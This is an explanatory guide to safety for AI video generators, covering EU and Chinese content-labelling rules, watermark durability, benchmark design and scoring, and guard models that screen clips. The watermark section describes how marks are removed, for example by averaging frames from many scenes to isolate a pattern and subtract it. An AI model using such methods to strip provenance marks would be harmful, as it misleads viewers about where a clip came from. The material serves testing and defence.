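Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that AI-written text can't be a deep fake under the Act. Deployers have to label it only if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An invented quotation in a private message could do serious damage without requiring a label, which is a good reason not to use a labelling law as a complete policy on harm.

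The Commission states that a label doesn't make illegal content legal, so a labelled sexual deepfake is subject to the same criminal law as an unlabelled one. Deepfakes that are evidently artistic or satirical also need disclosure, but in a form that doesn't spoil the work, such as a note in the closing credits.

### Labelling rules for a medium that lasts

The duty to label took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act also requires companies that provide generators to add marks that software can read. Generators already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), and images, audio and video generated before August don't need a mark or a label. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

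Companies can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to obey the law and show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission's list of signatories to the section for providers includes OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not xAI, Runway, ByteDance or Kuaishou.

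China has gone further in putting duties on platforms. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible or audible labels on AI content that could mislead the public, as well as information hidden in the file. Platforms must check uploaded files for that information and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none, but the user declares that AI was involved or the platform detects signs of it, they must warn viewers that the content may be AI-generated. In the EU, platforms that only host other people's content generally have no duties as deployers.

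Both systems treat video differently when it comes to where the label goes. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* sets out most of the European instructions:

| Medium | EU code | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text | At the top or near the headline | At the start, the end or a suitable point in between |
| Image | Somewhere viewers will notice, such as a top corner | In a conspicuous place |
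| Audio | A short spoken notice or a recognisable sound at the start | A spoken notice or rhythm at the start, the end or a suitable point in between |
| Video | At the start, at regular intervals where possible, and after any interruption | On the opening picture and around the player, with optional labels in the middle and at the end |

A photograph shows its label for as long as someone looks at it, but a label in a video can disappear before the viewer notices it. China's technical standard requires the label on the opening picture to last at least two seconds. A 30-second clip can therefore run for 28 seconds without a label, and three seconds copied from the middle would then have no visible label. The Commission says that a label at the beginning isn't enough if the deployer can foresee that people will miss it, and that the deployer should repeat the label later where possible.

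For a short generated clip, the simplest solution is to keep the label on screen throughout. This takes little effort and protects people who see only an excerpt. Filmmakers may reasonably object, which is why the EU allows a lighter approach for evidently creative work. China lets a provider supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

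Live video is more difficult. The Commission allows providers to leave machine-readable marks out of real-time content that nobody records or passes on, if marking isn't technically feasible and viewers know the content is artificial. This suits a video game but doesn't help someone on a call with a fraudster, who has no intention of telling them the video is artificial.

### How well the marks survive

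Companies use several kinds of mark because each fails in different ways. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that the code generally requires at least two layers of marking, typically a digitally signed metadata record inside the file that identifies it as AI-generated and a watermark hidden in the content itself. A video's soundtrack needs its own mark, which should help if someone extracts the voice and posts it alone.

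Metadata is easy to read and difficult to forge, but easy to lose. Recording the screen makes a new file without it, and many platforms remove it when they compress an upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with intact metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to click on the description to see the notice. That was before the European rules took effect, so platforms may do better now.

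Visible watermarks survive compression and screen recording, but people can crop, blur or paint over them. OpenAI made Sora's watermark move around the picture, which makes cropping much less effective. 404 Media reported that websites offering to erase it appeared within days of Sora 2's launch. At launch, all Sora 2 videos had a visible watermark, but by March 2026 OpenAI promised one only on "many" of them. OpenAI had let paying users of the first Sora product download videos without a watermark, because artists found that it interfered with their work.

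A hidden watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect. A video has far more room for one than a photograph, because the detector can combine evidence from many frames. Suppose the detector gives each frame a score, which averages zero in unmarked frames and $\mu$ in marked ones, and varies randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the random variation is independent from one frame to the next, the strength of the evidence from $n$ frames is

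$$z = \frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

If $\mu$ is only a fifth of $\sigma$, one frame gives a $z$ of 0.2, which is too low to detect the watermark. The 720 frames of a 30-second clip give 5.4, which an unmarked clip would reach about once in 25 million times. The 72 frames of a three-second excerpt give only 1.7, which an unmarked clip would reach about one time in 22. A watermark that is reliable in the full clip can therefore be unreliable in a short excerpt. Extra frames help less in real clips, because neighbouring frames are so similar.

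The extra frames also help people who want to remove the watermark. If every frame contains the same pattern, someone can average frames from many different scenes until the pictures blur together and the pattern stands out, then subtract it. If the pattern changes with every frame, averaging neighbouring frames of a still scene weakens it. Dropping frames or changing the speed can cause errors in a detector that checks for a specific pattern at a specific moment.

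The code requires providers to forbid users from removing marks, but this is unlikely to deter someone already breaking the law. Open-source systems aren't exempt from the EU rules, but a person running an open-weight model at home can often switch off the watermark. So a missing mark is very weak evidence that a clip is real, though a detected mark is still good evidence that it came from AI.

Even a mark that lasts tells viewers only where a clip came from, so labels should support the rules on harm, not replace them.

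### Writing a rule that covers video

A good rule describes the harm first, then the media it applies to, and then anything reviewers need to do differently for video. A rule that would cover the drink-spiking clip might read:

> Do not make or share content that encourages people to drug someone without their knowledge. This applies to words, pictures, sound and video. Judge a sequence as a whole, including any act it leads viewers to believe happened between shots.

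The last sentence matters most for video, but it would also help with a comic strip. For misleading footage of a real person, the equivalent rule could be:

> Do not falsely show a real person saying or doing something if people are likely to believe it and it could cause serious harm. This applies however the content was made, including by changing its speed or order or by repeating parts of it.

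This would cover every clip in the table of examples that Meta's old rule missed, as long as people were likely to believe it. An obvious loop might still be allowed, as the Board thought the Biden clip should be. The rule is too narrow for sexual deepfakes, which need their own rule because they do harm even if nobody believes them.

Before adopting a rule, its writer should test it on the same harmful example as text, as a still image and as a video, each made with and without AI. If the rule gives different verdicts on versions that do the same harm, it has a gap. The writer should then test a harmless example, such as an obvious parody, in the same way to check that closing the gap hasn't made the rule too broad.

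The following table applies this approach to the main types of harm. "Yes" means a well-written rule for text or images already describes the harm and only needs to be extended to video.

| Harm | Does the text rule suffice? | Does the image rule suffice? | What to add for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and cruelty | Partly: it may not cover graphic detail | Partly: it covers what one frame shows | Judge how the act begins, how long it lasts and how it ends |
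| Sexual images of children | No | Yes | No new prohibition, but check every part of the clip |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | No | Yes, for the picture | Cover the person's voice as well as their face and body |
| Harm that depends on the order of events | Yes, if it covers implied acts | Only if it covers sequences of pictures | Judge the frames in order, including what viewers will infer |
| False words or actions by a real person | Mostly: it covers forged quotations | Partly: it may leave out the voice | Cover voice, words and actions, including changes to speed, order or repetition |
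| Live impersonation | No | No | Establish whose likeness the customer is using before the call, or monitor the call |
| Fabricated events | Yes | Yes | No new prohibition, but don't count matching clips as independent evidence |
| Dangerous techniques | Partly: it may miss a silent demonstration | Partly: it may miss what movement teaches | Judge what viewers could learn from the movements, even if the words are harmless |
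| Stunts and self-harm | Mostly | Mostly | Consider whether the outcome makes the act look safe or appealing |
| Flashing images | No | No | Measure every frame against the web limits for flashing |

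## Building a safety test for a video generator and scoring it

To check whether a generator follows the rules, a tester gives it a set of requests and counts the harmful clips it produces. The count depends on the tester's choices, from the wording of the requests to the number of frames the judge sees. A generator can score well because it can't animate a fight, or because the punch wasn't in the frames the judge saw.

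### Choosing the categories

Most testers begin with a list of harms. In *T2VSafetyBench*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) drew up 12 categories from the usage policies of AI companies and a survey of safety practitioners. Eleven, including gore and discrimination, could also apply to still images. The twelfth, temporal risk, covers clips in which each frame looks harmless but the sequence doesn't. In one of their examples, a kindly god turns into a vengeful demon. Some believers would find that offensive, but the same frames in reverse order would tell a story of redemption.

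The final version of *T2VSafetyBench* has 14 categories because it splits temporal risk into three: harmful sequences of actions, things that transform into something else, and elements such as subtitles that become harmful once viewers connect them. The split is useful because a generator may be good at transformations but unable to show a series of actions, and a single score would hide the difference.

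Potter and colleagues kept temporal risk as a category in VMDT, the benchmark that also covers flashing. Their 780 prompts for generators cover 13 categories, an average of 60 each, which is too few to detect rare failures reliably. If a generator made a harmful clip for 5% of prompts, a test of 60 prompts would produce no harmful clips about once in 22 tries.

An average score across all categories is hard to interpret because it can give an unauthorised logo the same weight as a sexual image of a child, so testers should report each category separately. They also need legal advice before running any prompt about child sexual abuse, since a successful attempt would create illegal material.

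Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, describe a wider group of clips, in which each scene is harmless alone but the whole clip is harmful. A clip might cut from a family arriving at a refugee centre to rats climbing out of a drain. This insults the family whichever scene comes first, so the harm need not depend on order. In a study with 20 people, those who watched full clips called 96% of them harmful, while those who saw only the separate scenes called 2.5% harmful. No participant saw a full clip with its scenes reordered, so the study can't show how much the order mattered. Wang and colleagues built their collection to test models that take video as input, but someone testing a generator could write prompts on the same principle.

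### Writing prompts and choosing starting pictures

Real users' prompts are more realistic than invented ones, but the way testers select them can bias the test. Of the 4,400 prompts in the 2024 version of T2VSafetyBench, 2,325 came from a large collection of real requests. Miao and colleagues considered only requests that a text classifier rated at least 80% likely to be offensive, then chose among them by hand. This favours prompts that sound bad. A request for a man to hold his closed hand over a woman's glass while she waves to a friend would probably not have qualified. GPT-4 wrote another 1,230, and the researchers removed many that repeated earlier ones. The rest came from methods for getting past filters.

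Potter and colleagues adapted many of their prompts from a benchmark for still images by adding movement, and wrote new ones for temporal risk and physical harm. An adapted prompt will usually produce a clip whose harm is visible in one frame, so a test made mostly of such prompts will make frame checkers look better than they are. Collections of existing videos have a similar bias. *Beyond the Explicit* (2026), a paper on detecting harm in short videos, notes that most of these collections concentrate on overt violations.

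For image-to-video generators, the tester also has to choose starting pictures. For *SafeGen-Bench*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 392 pairs of a picture and a prompt, in which both the picture and the prompt were meant to seem harmless alone. One pair combines pictures of two presidential candidates with a request for them to hug. Not every pair meets that standard, since one of the paper's sample prompts describes one person stabbing another. Blocking such a prompt shows only that a generator can detect harm in the text.

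The comparison can also be unfair if the generators fit the starting picture differently. Of the five generators that Ma and colleagues tested, three cropped the picture and two resized it. Cropping might remove a knife at the edge of the picture, which would make that generator seem safer than one that kept the knife in view.

Current generators accept more than a picture and a prompt. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, covered every combination of two or more inputs from text, images, audio and video. There are

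$$\binom{4}{2}+\binom{4}{3}+\binom{4}{4}=6+4+1=11$$

such combinations, and the benchmark has 11,024 harmful requests spread across them. Experts judged each input separately and then the request as a whole. In 1,450 requests every input was harmless alone, in 2,350 every input was harmful, and the remaining 7,224 were a mixture. Other testers should copy this labelling, because it shows whether a generator fails on obvious material or only on combinations.

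### Adding harmless controls

If a test contains only harmful requests, a generator that refuses everything will get a perfect score. None of these four benchmarks reports how often the generators refused harmless requests. Jiang and colleagues wrote 550 harmless requests, but used them only to test software that screens requests before generation. One such program, GuardReasoner-Omni, caught more of the harmful requests than the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni (71.5% versus 61.4%), but it also flagged more of the harmless ones (24.0% versus 10.2%).

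A good control differs from the harmful request only in the detail that makes it harmful. For the drink-spiking clip, the tester could ask for the same scene with the man picking a fly out of the drink instead. Ma and colleagues describe a picture of hands beside a knife that fits either a prompt about chopping vegetables or one about self-harm. If a generator refuses both prompts, it is probably reacting to the knife.

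The tester should score whether the generator made what the control asked for. A generator that can't show a man picking a fly out of a glass probably can't show him drugging the drink either.

### When a weak generator looks safe

The share of requests that lead to a harmful clip depends on two things. If a generator refuses a share $r$ of harmful requests, and a share $c$ of the clips it does make show the harm, then

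$$\text{harmful clips per request} = (1-r)\,c.$$

Suppose generator A refuses no requests but shows the requested act in only 10% of its clips. Generator B refuses 80% of requests and shows the act in 90% of the clips it makes. A produces 10 harmful clips per 100 requests and B produces 18, so A looks safer although it has no protection. If the next version of A can animate as well as B, it will produce 90 harmful clips per 100 requests.

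In the 2024 T2VSafetyBench results, human reviewers judged 90.6% of Pika's clips in the temporal risk category unsafe, but only 4.3% of Gen2's, 3.5% of Stable Video Diffusion's and 3.2% of Open-Sora's. Miao and colleagues concluded that the other three were too weak to produce the movements and transformations the prompts asked for. Choosing a generator by these figures would therefore have meant rejecting Pika because it was the only one of the four that could follow the prompts.

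Ma and colleagues dealt with this by publishing two scores. GPT-4o rated how unsafe each clip was, and another model rated how well it matched the prompt:

| Generator | Unsafety score (lower is safer) | Match with the prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 |

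Gen-3 Turbo was the safest generator and the worst at following prompts. It did poorly even on a harmless request for a woman dancing in the road. Filters also explain part of its safety score, because the two commercial services, Kling and Runway, rejected some requests. The effects of weak prompt-following and filtering are hard to separate because the harmful prompts were used to measure both quality and safety. A generator that leaves out half of a violent prompt scores lower on quality and better on safety. Matched harmless prompts, used as controls, would measure ability more cleanly.

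All five generators date from 2023 or 2024, and Kling has since reached version 4.0. The table still illustrates the scoring problem well, but it is a poor guide to what people can generate today.

### Testing with sound and at full length

Miao, Potter, Ma and their colleagues all had a model judge still frames, so their methods would miss anything harmful in a soundtrack. Picture and sound can also be harmless separately but harmful together, for example if a voice talks about an infestation of rats while the family arrives at the refugee centre. To find the source of the harm, a tester can have different people judge the full clip, the picture alone and the sound alone.

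Jiang and colleagues tested generators that produce sound, including two recent ones, and had experts watch the results. These are the shares of requests that led to the intended harm:

| Generator | Requests that led to the harmful clip | Input combinations tested |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 91.7% | 11 |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 78.8% | 4 |
| MiniMax H3 | 73.2% | 10 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 34.0% | 11 |

Seedance ran as a commercial service with its own safeguards, while the other three are open models, so the difference doesn't show that Seedance's underlying model is safer. The result suggests that a company's safeguards can stop many harmful requests and still let through about a third of a difficult set. None of these benchmarks covers Seedance's successor, Seedance 2.5.

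The clips in the older tests were also short. Those in the 2024 version of T2VSafetyBench lasted from 3 to 16 seconds, and those in VMDT lasted less than 10. A separate part of VMDT, which tested whether generators follow prompts with a change of scene, left out VideoCrafter2 because its clips were so short. A 30-second clip is long enough to show someone setting up a harmful act, carrying it out and hiding the evidence. Testers should use both the default length and the longest one users can choose. If users can extend a clip in further rounds, testers should extend it too, because a clip that starts out harmless may become harmful.

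### How many seeds to run

One clip per prompt can't show what a user would get by trying several seeds. If each clip has a probability $p$ of being harmful and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful clip in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a prompt produces a harmful clip 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one is about 19% with four seeds, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Twenty clips of the maximum length would cost less than 30 yuan at Vidu Q4 Preview's introductory price.

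This formula assumes that every prompt is equally risky. If instead one prompt in twenty always produces a harmful clip and the others never do, the average is still 5% per clip, but the share of prompts that produce a harmful clip stays at 5% however many seeds the tester runs. Real generators probably fall between these two cases. With an average of 5% per clip and four independent seeds, that share can be at most 19%. The tester should run several seeds for each prompt and count how many prompts produce at least one harmful clip.

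Miao and colleagues generated four clips per prompt. Potter and colleagues seem to have generated only one, since their judge gave roughly 4,350 verdicts on 5,460 requests across seven generators. Jiang and colleagues also had fewer clips than requests. The last two studies are useful for comparing generators on a first attempt, but they can't show how quickly the risk grows when someone keeps trying.

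More seeds don't replace more prompts. Four clips from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than four clips from different prompts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for one prompt, a test with $k$ clips per prompt is only as precise as one with

$$\frac{\text{number of clips}}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent clips. With 100 prompts, four seeds each and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 clips are worth 160. A sensible compromise is to run four seeds for every prompt and twenty for a random selection of them.

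Testers also need fresh seeds for the final score. If 1,000 prompts each have a 5% chance of producing a harmful clip, the first run will yield about 50. If testers keep only those 50 prompts and score the clips they already have, they will report a rate of 100%. If they generate a new clip from each of the 50 prompts with new seeds, they will find about two or three harmful ones.

The same effect can make a useless fix look effective. If a developer changes a filter and reruns only the 50 failed prompts with new seeds, the number of harmful clips will fall by about 95%, even if the change did nothing. The developer should instead run the old and new versions on all the prompts, with seeds that nobody used while designing the fix. Some prompts should also stay secret until the final test, because developers may otherwise adapt the filter to the prompts' wording.

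### Choosing and checking the judge

A judge model can't report an event it never saw. If it receives $n$ evenly spaced frames from a clip of $L$ seconds, and a harmful event is visible for $d$ seconds at a random moment, the chance that a frame includes the event is about $nd/L$, up to a maximum of 1. For an event lasting half a second:

| Clip length | Frames the judge sees | Chance of seeing the event |
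|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 17% |
| 30 seconds | 30 | 50% |

If 20% of a generator's 30-second clips contained such an event and nothing else revealed it, a judge who saw ten frames of each clip would find it in only about 3% of the clips. Potter and colleagues' choice of ten frames was reasonable for the clips of the time, but a tester who used ten frames for a current generator would miss much more.

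Giving a judge more frames helps only if it can connect them. Wang and colleagues gave three models between 2 and 64 frames from clips whose scenes were harmless on their own. Accuracy rose sharply up to eight frames, but changed by no more than 1.7 points after that. Eight frames were probably enough to show every scene, so the remaining errors probably came from failing to work out what the scenes meant together.

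Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 44.3% of these harmful clips when it had definitions of the forbidden categories, and GPT-5.4 identified 14.5%. On the same clips, one judge would report about three times as much harm as the other. A model got credit only if both its verdict and its explanation were correct, so the figures for verdicts alone may be higher. Newer models may also do better, and Wang and colleagues improved the accuracy of their strongest models by more than 60 points through training. But a tester can't assume that a model that describes videos well will also detect this kind of harm.

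The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. Potter and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a clip contained "direct and explicit harmful" content. The drink-spiking clip arguably contains none, so a judge that followed the instruction exactly would pass it. They also showed the judge the user's prompt, as did Miao and colleagues, though both teams told it to base its verdict on the frames. A judge that has been shown the prompt may report what the user asked for even when the clip doesn't show it, which would make a weak generator look more harmful than it is. It's safer to give the judge only the rule and the clip.

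Researchers have checked their judges against people in different ways:

| Researchers | What the judge scored | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | One frame per second | Correlation of 0.83 with people, and between 0.60 and 0.89 in individual categories |
| Potter and colleagues | Ten frames per clip | 85.5% agreement, and between 72.4% and 95.8% in individual categories |
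| Ma and colleagues | Several frames per clip | No new check, as they relied on earlier research |
| Jiang and colleagues | Clips with sound | Three models agreed with each other on 62.3% of clips, so experts took over |

These figures aren't comparable. A correlation shows whether the judge and people tend to give high scores to the same clips, but the judge can still be too strict or too lenient. For disturbing content from Pika, GPT-4 labeled 73.4% of clips unsafe, while people labeled 97.8% unsafe. The choice of judge also changed which generator ranked worst. GPT-4's labels gave Open-Sora the highest average rate of unsafe clips, narrowly ahead of Pika, while people's labels gave Pika the highest rate by nearly seven points.

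Simple agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. If 5% of clips are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless will agree with people 95% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here both are 0.95, so kappa is zero. This may be relevant to VMDT's temporal risk category, where agreement was 92.9% but the generators often failed to produce the harm. The judge could have got most of those clips right without understanding sequences at all.

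Another weakness of Potter and colleagues' check is that the two researchers looked at 435 of the judge's verdicts and recorded whether they agreed, instead of judging the clips first. Knowing the verdict may have led them to accept it in doubtful cases, so agreement might otherwise have been lower. Agreement was lowest for violence and weapons, which is surprising because they seem easy to see.

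A single agreement figure also doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take video as input and respond in text, so its results don't measure the safety of video generators, but its check of judges is a good example to follow. GPT-4o agreed with people on 88.2% of the responses, but it wrongly flagged 19.7% of the harmless ones and missed only 3.9% of the harmful ones. Adjusting another judge's threshold using some of the human labels raised its agreement on the rest to 91.0%.

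Jiang and colleagues had three experts independently judge all 32,592 clips. The experts were unanimous on 96.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.933 (using a version of the statistic for more than two raters). This is strong evidence that the task was clear, but at one minute per clip, each expert would have needed 543 hours, which is more than most testers could spend. A faster method is to have people judge every clip on which the models disagree and a random sample of the others. The sample is essential because the models can all make the same mistake. In this study, they missed some harm that came from picture and sound together.

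### Which rate to report

Even a judge with a good record can distort a low rate. If the true share of harmful clips is $p$, the judge's recall is $R$ and it wrongly flags a share $F$ of harmless clips, the share it flags is

$$q = pR + (1-p)F.$$

With a true rate of 5%, a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the judge flags 9.25% of clips, nearly twice the true rate. If the developer then halves the true rate, the judge's figure falls only to about 7.1%, so a large improvement looks small. A tester who knows $R$ and $F$ from a human check can work backwards:

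$$p = \frac{q-F}{R-F}.$$

If the tester measured $R$ and $F$ on short, silent clips, those values may be wrong for long clips with dialogue, which would make the correction wrong too.

A report should also state what it counts as the total. Potter and colleagues divided the number of harmful clips by the number of requests, including refused ones. Dividing by accepted requests instead gives a different impression of the same results. These figures are for their direct requests, with the last column calculated from the other two:

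| Generator | Requests accepted | Harmful clips per 100 requests | Harmful clips per 100 accepted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Reel | 19% | 8 | 42 |
| Luma | 58% | 19 | 33 |
| VideoCrafter2 | 100% | 34 | 34 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 100% | 45 | 45 |
| Pika | 95% | 52 | 55 |

Nova Reel made the fewest harmful clips because it refused most of the requests. When it accepted one, the clip was harmful about as often as with CogVideoX, which had no filter. The generators accepted different sets of requests, so the last column isn't a fair ranking. Still, it suggests that Nova Reel would be much less safe if users found harmful requests that it didn't detect.

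The Seedance figure also depends on whether refusals count as safe results. Jiang and colleagues counted them as safe, and their four generators produced 4,304 fewer clips than there were requests. If all of the missing clips were refusals by Seedance, 34% of its requests led to harmful clips, but 56% of its finished clips were harmful. The 34% figure is more useful for judging how well the whole service works, and the 56% figure for deciding whether it needs a better check on finished clips.

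A tester should publish the refusal rate for harmful requests, the share of finished clips that are harmful, and the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful clip over a stated number of seeds. The tester should also publish the refusal rate for harmless control prompts, because a company can improve the other three figures by refusing more. Each figure should come with the number of prompts and a margin of error that accounts for several clips coming from the same prompt.

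### Harms these benchmarks don't measure

None of these benchmarks measures whether a viewer could learn a dangerous technique from a clip. T2VSafetyBench has a category for illegal activities, but its judge only has to decide whether the clip shows one. A clip of a burglar opening a lock in half a second would count the same as a slow, accurate demonstration, though only the demonstration could teach someone to pick locks.

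Researchers who study still images have begun to make this distinction. *FVH-Bench* (2026) separately measures whether an image generator refuses, whether the image contains the requested harm and whether someone could use the result. For video, qualified reviewers could judge whether the steps shown are correct and complete. Testers could also safely measure a generator's general ability to teach by asking it for a clip on tying a bowline. They would then compare how many beginners can tie the knot after watching the clip with how many can after reading its transcript.

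The tests also omit sustained impersonation. None measured whether a private person's face and voice stay convincing for 30 seconds. Miao and colleagues tested whether generators would depict public figures, and Gen2 did so in every clip. Ma and colleagues included celebrities and privacy. But both looked for a recognisable person in a few seconds of silent video, so a photograph would have served almost as well. Jiang and colleagues accepted voices as input, but impersonation isn't one of their five categories.

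A tester could recruit volunteers who agree to let the generator copy them, then show the clips to their friends and colleagues alongside real recordings. Comparing 5-second and 30-second versions, with and without sound, would show whether extra time makes the fake more believable or gives people more chances to notice a mistake. To test live impersonation, the tester would have to arrange calls with consenting study participants and count how many accept the caller as someone they know.

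## Screening a clip before the user receives it

Before a company delivers a clip, it can check the request, the pictures, the sound or all three. Some checks can run while the generator makes the clip, which takes at least several seconds, so screening need not add much to the user's wait. In the first Sora, OpenAI used this time to run moderation checks with a customised version of GPT.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
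|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Requests that name the harm | Harm that the generator adds | Very low, and each block saves the cost of a clip |
| Sampled frames | Harmful pictures that stay in view | Brief pictures, and harm in the order of events | A few pictures per clip |
| Every frame | Any harmful picture | Harm in the order of events | 720 pictures for 30 seconds at 24 frames per second |
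| Clip-level checker | Events that unfold over several frames, if the model can follow them | Brief events, if the model samples frames | Often a few seconds per clip |
| Transcript | Harmful words | Silent actions, tone and whose voice it is | Transcription and a text check |

### What a request predicts

In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to filter prompts. It blocked 366 of 374 requests for harmful video and none of 225 harmless requests, taking about 0.04 seconds per request. The eight harmful requests it missed didn't produce any harmful video. A company would hardly need another check if all users made requests as direct as these.

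All of those harmful requests named the harm. The researchers also tried 509 requests that didn't. The filter would have blocked 21.8% of them, and harm appeared in 21.2% of the videos. This set included 130 plainly innocent requests on risky subjects, and 23.8% of those produced videos with unrequested harm. The rate for ordinary harmless requests was 2.7%, which the researchers attribute to labelling mistakes. A stricter filter wouldn't solve this, because it would also have to block the three-quarters of those innocent requests on risky subjects that produced harmless videos.

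Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives the example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict". That request could produce a video of soldiers waiting at a checkpoint or one of a massacre.

Zou and colleagues try to predict the result without generating any video. Their program uses a language model to predict the beginning, middle and end of the clip, finds the earliest stage that seems likely to lead to harm, and rewrites the request from there. They report that this reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 52.44% on average. But the prediction may not match what the generator produces, and another seed could produce something worse. A company therefore has to check the finished clip too, which means paying to generate some clips that nobody receives.

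### How many frames to check

Eight evenly spaced frames in a 30-second clip are 3.75 seconds apart. If something harmful is visible for one second, the chance that one of the eight frames shows it is 1/3.75, or about 27%. The same arithmetic applies to a judge model that sees only some of the frames.

The sampling rates that developers use or recommend vary a lot. The first Sora's checks sampled two frames per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content, according to OpenAI. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which describes a real-time video editor, suggests taking frames from the beginning, middle and end. The following table applies these rates to a 30-second clip at 24 frames per second:

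| Frames checked | Chance of sampling a one-second event | A half-second event | A two-frame image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most 10% | At most 5% | Under 1% |
| 8 | 27% | 13% | 2% |
| 30 (one per second) | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| 60 (two per second) | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| 720 (all of them) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Checking two frames per second is enough to detect most acts, but it can miss an image that appears for a twelfth of a second. A company should check every frame for sexual images of children.

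Checking more frames also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless frame had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, and one failed frame were enough to block a clip, the checker would wrongly block 0.8% of harmless clips with eight frames and 51% of those with 720. In practice the increase is much smaller, because neighbouring frames are similar and tend to pass or fail together. In the streaming study, going from two frames per second to all 16 raised the share of harmless videos interrupted from 0.9% to 1.3%. It also raised the checking time for a five-second video from 2.24 to 4.55 seconds.

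In their earlier study of frame order, Cao and colleagues took 107 harmful clips that had passed a check of eight sampled frames and checked all 97 frames of each. They found an unsafe frame in 35 clips, while the other 72 passed on every frame. A more capable model, given the frames one at a time, flagged only about a quarter of a sample of 29 such clips. Some of the harm still missed depends on the order of the frames.

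### Detecting the order of events

A checker that receives the whole clip may not use the order of its frames. One cheap way for a company to screen clips is to compare each one with descriptions of forbidden acts, using a video-text encoder, a model that scores how well a clip matches a sentence. Cao and colleagues tested a common encoder, X-CLIP, on 168 real clips of people doing things, and shuffled the frames of each clip eight times. The average match score was 0.2429 with the frames in order and 0.2430 with them shuffled.

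They summarised the result with AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against false alarms. If you pick one ordered clip and one shuffled clip at random, the AUC is the chance that the detector gives the ordered clip the higher score. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. X-CLIP got 0.499, so it couldn't tell a clip from its shuffled version.

A detector that uses frame order did better, with an AUC of 0.74 at separating harmful clips from shuffled versions of the same clips. Human ratings in the same study reached 0.84. This shows that a model can use some of the information about harm in the frame order.

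However, the 0.74 is probably too favourable. The researchers used the same judge model to choose the harmful clips and to detect them, which they acknowledge makes the comparison partly circular. Harmful clips that the judge had wrongly passed never entered the test. Telling a clip from its shuffled version is also easier in one respect than the real task, because a shuffled clip looks scrambled, unlike an ordinary harmless one. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless clips the detector would block, so a company can't yet tell whether it would be usable.

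### How well guard models work on video

Guard models are AI models trained to detect forbidden content. In *SafeWatch*, Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) built one for video. A small network first divides the clip into events, and the guard receives one frame from each. This uses a limited number of frames better than taking them at even intervals, because even a short event gets a frame. But one frame can't show how a movement develops within an event.

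SafeWatch took 3.9 seconds per video and named the right category of harm for 72.0% of AI-generated test clips, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4o. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) later tested SafeWatch on AI-generated clips from the same collection and found an average accuracy of about 54% across the same six categories of harm. For illegal activities, accuracy was 23.1%, down from 76.2% in the earlier test. The two teams may not have used identical clips or settings, but a gap this large is a good reason for a company to test a guard model on its own clips before relying on it.

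SafeLens, the newer guard, works in two stages. A quick classifier gives a probability for each category, and if the highest is at least 90%, SafeLens returns that category as its verdict. Otherwise, a second model receives descriptions of the frames and reasons through the policy before deciding. The first stage takes about 0.04 seconds and the second about five. The average is 1.76 seconds per clip on a powerful chip, which suggests that about a third of clips needed the second stage.

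| Model | Average accuracy | Violence | Harmless clips passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 65.7% | 79.5% |
| OmniGuard-3B, after further training | 67.7% | 68.7% | 35.2% |
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 71.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 73.1% | 88.5% |

The average is a poor guide to which model a company should use, because it counts harmless clips as just one of seven categories, although they make up nearly all ordinary traffic. The retrained OmniGuard therefore comes second in this table despite flagging almost two-thirds of the harmless clips. SafeLens has the best average but stops about one harmless clip in five. The scores also understate how much harm these models would stop, because a violent clip labeled "abuse" counts as an error even though either label would block it. SafeLens samples at most one frame per second, so it can miss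 a half-second event.

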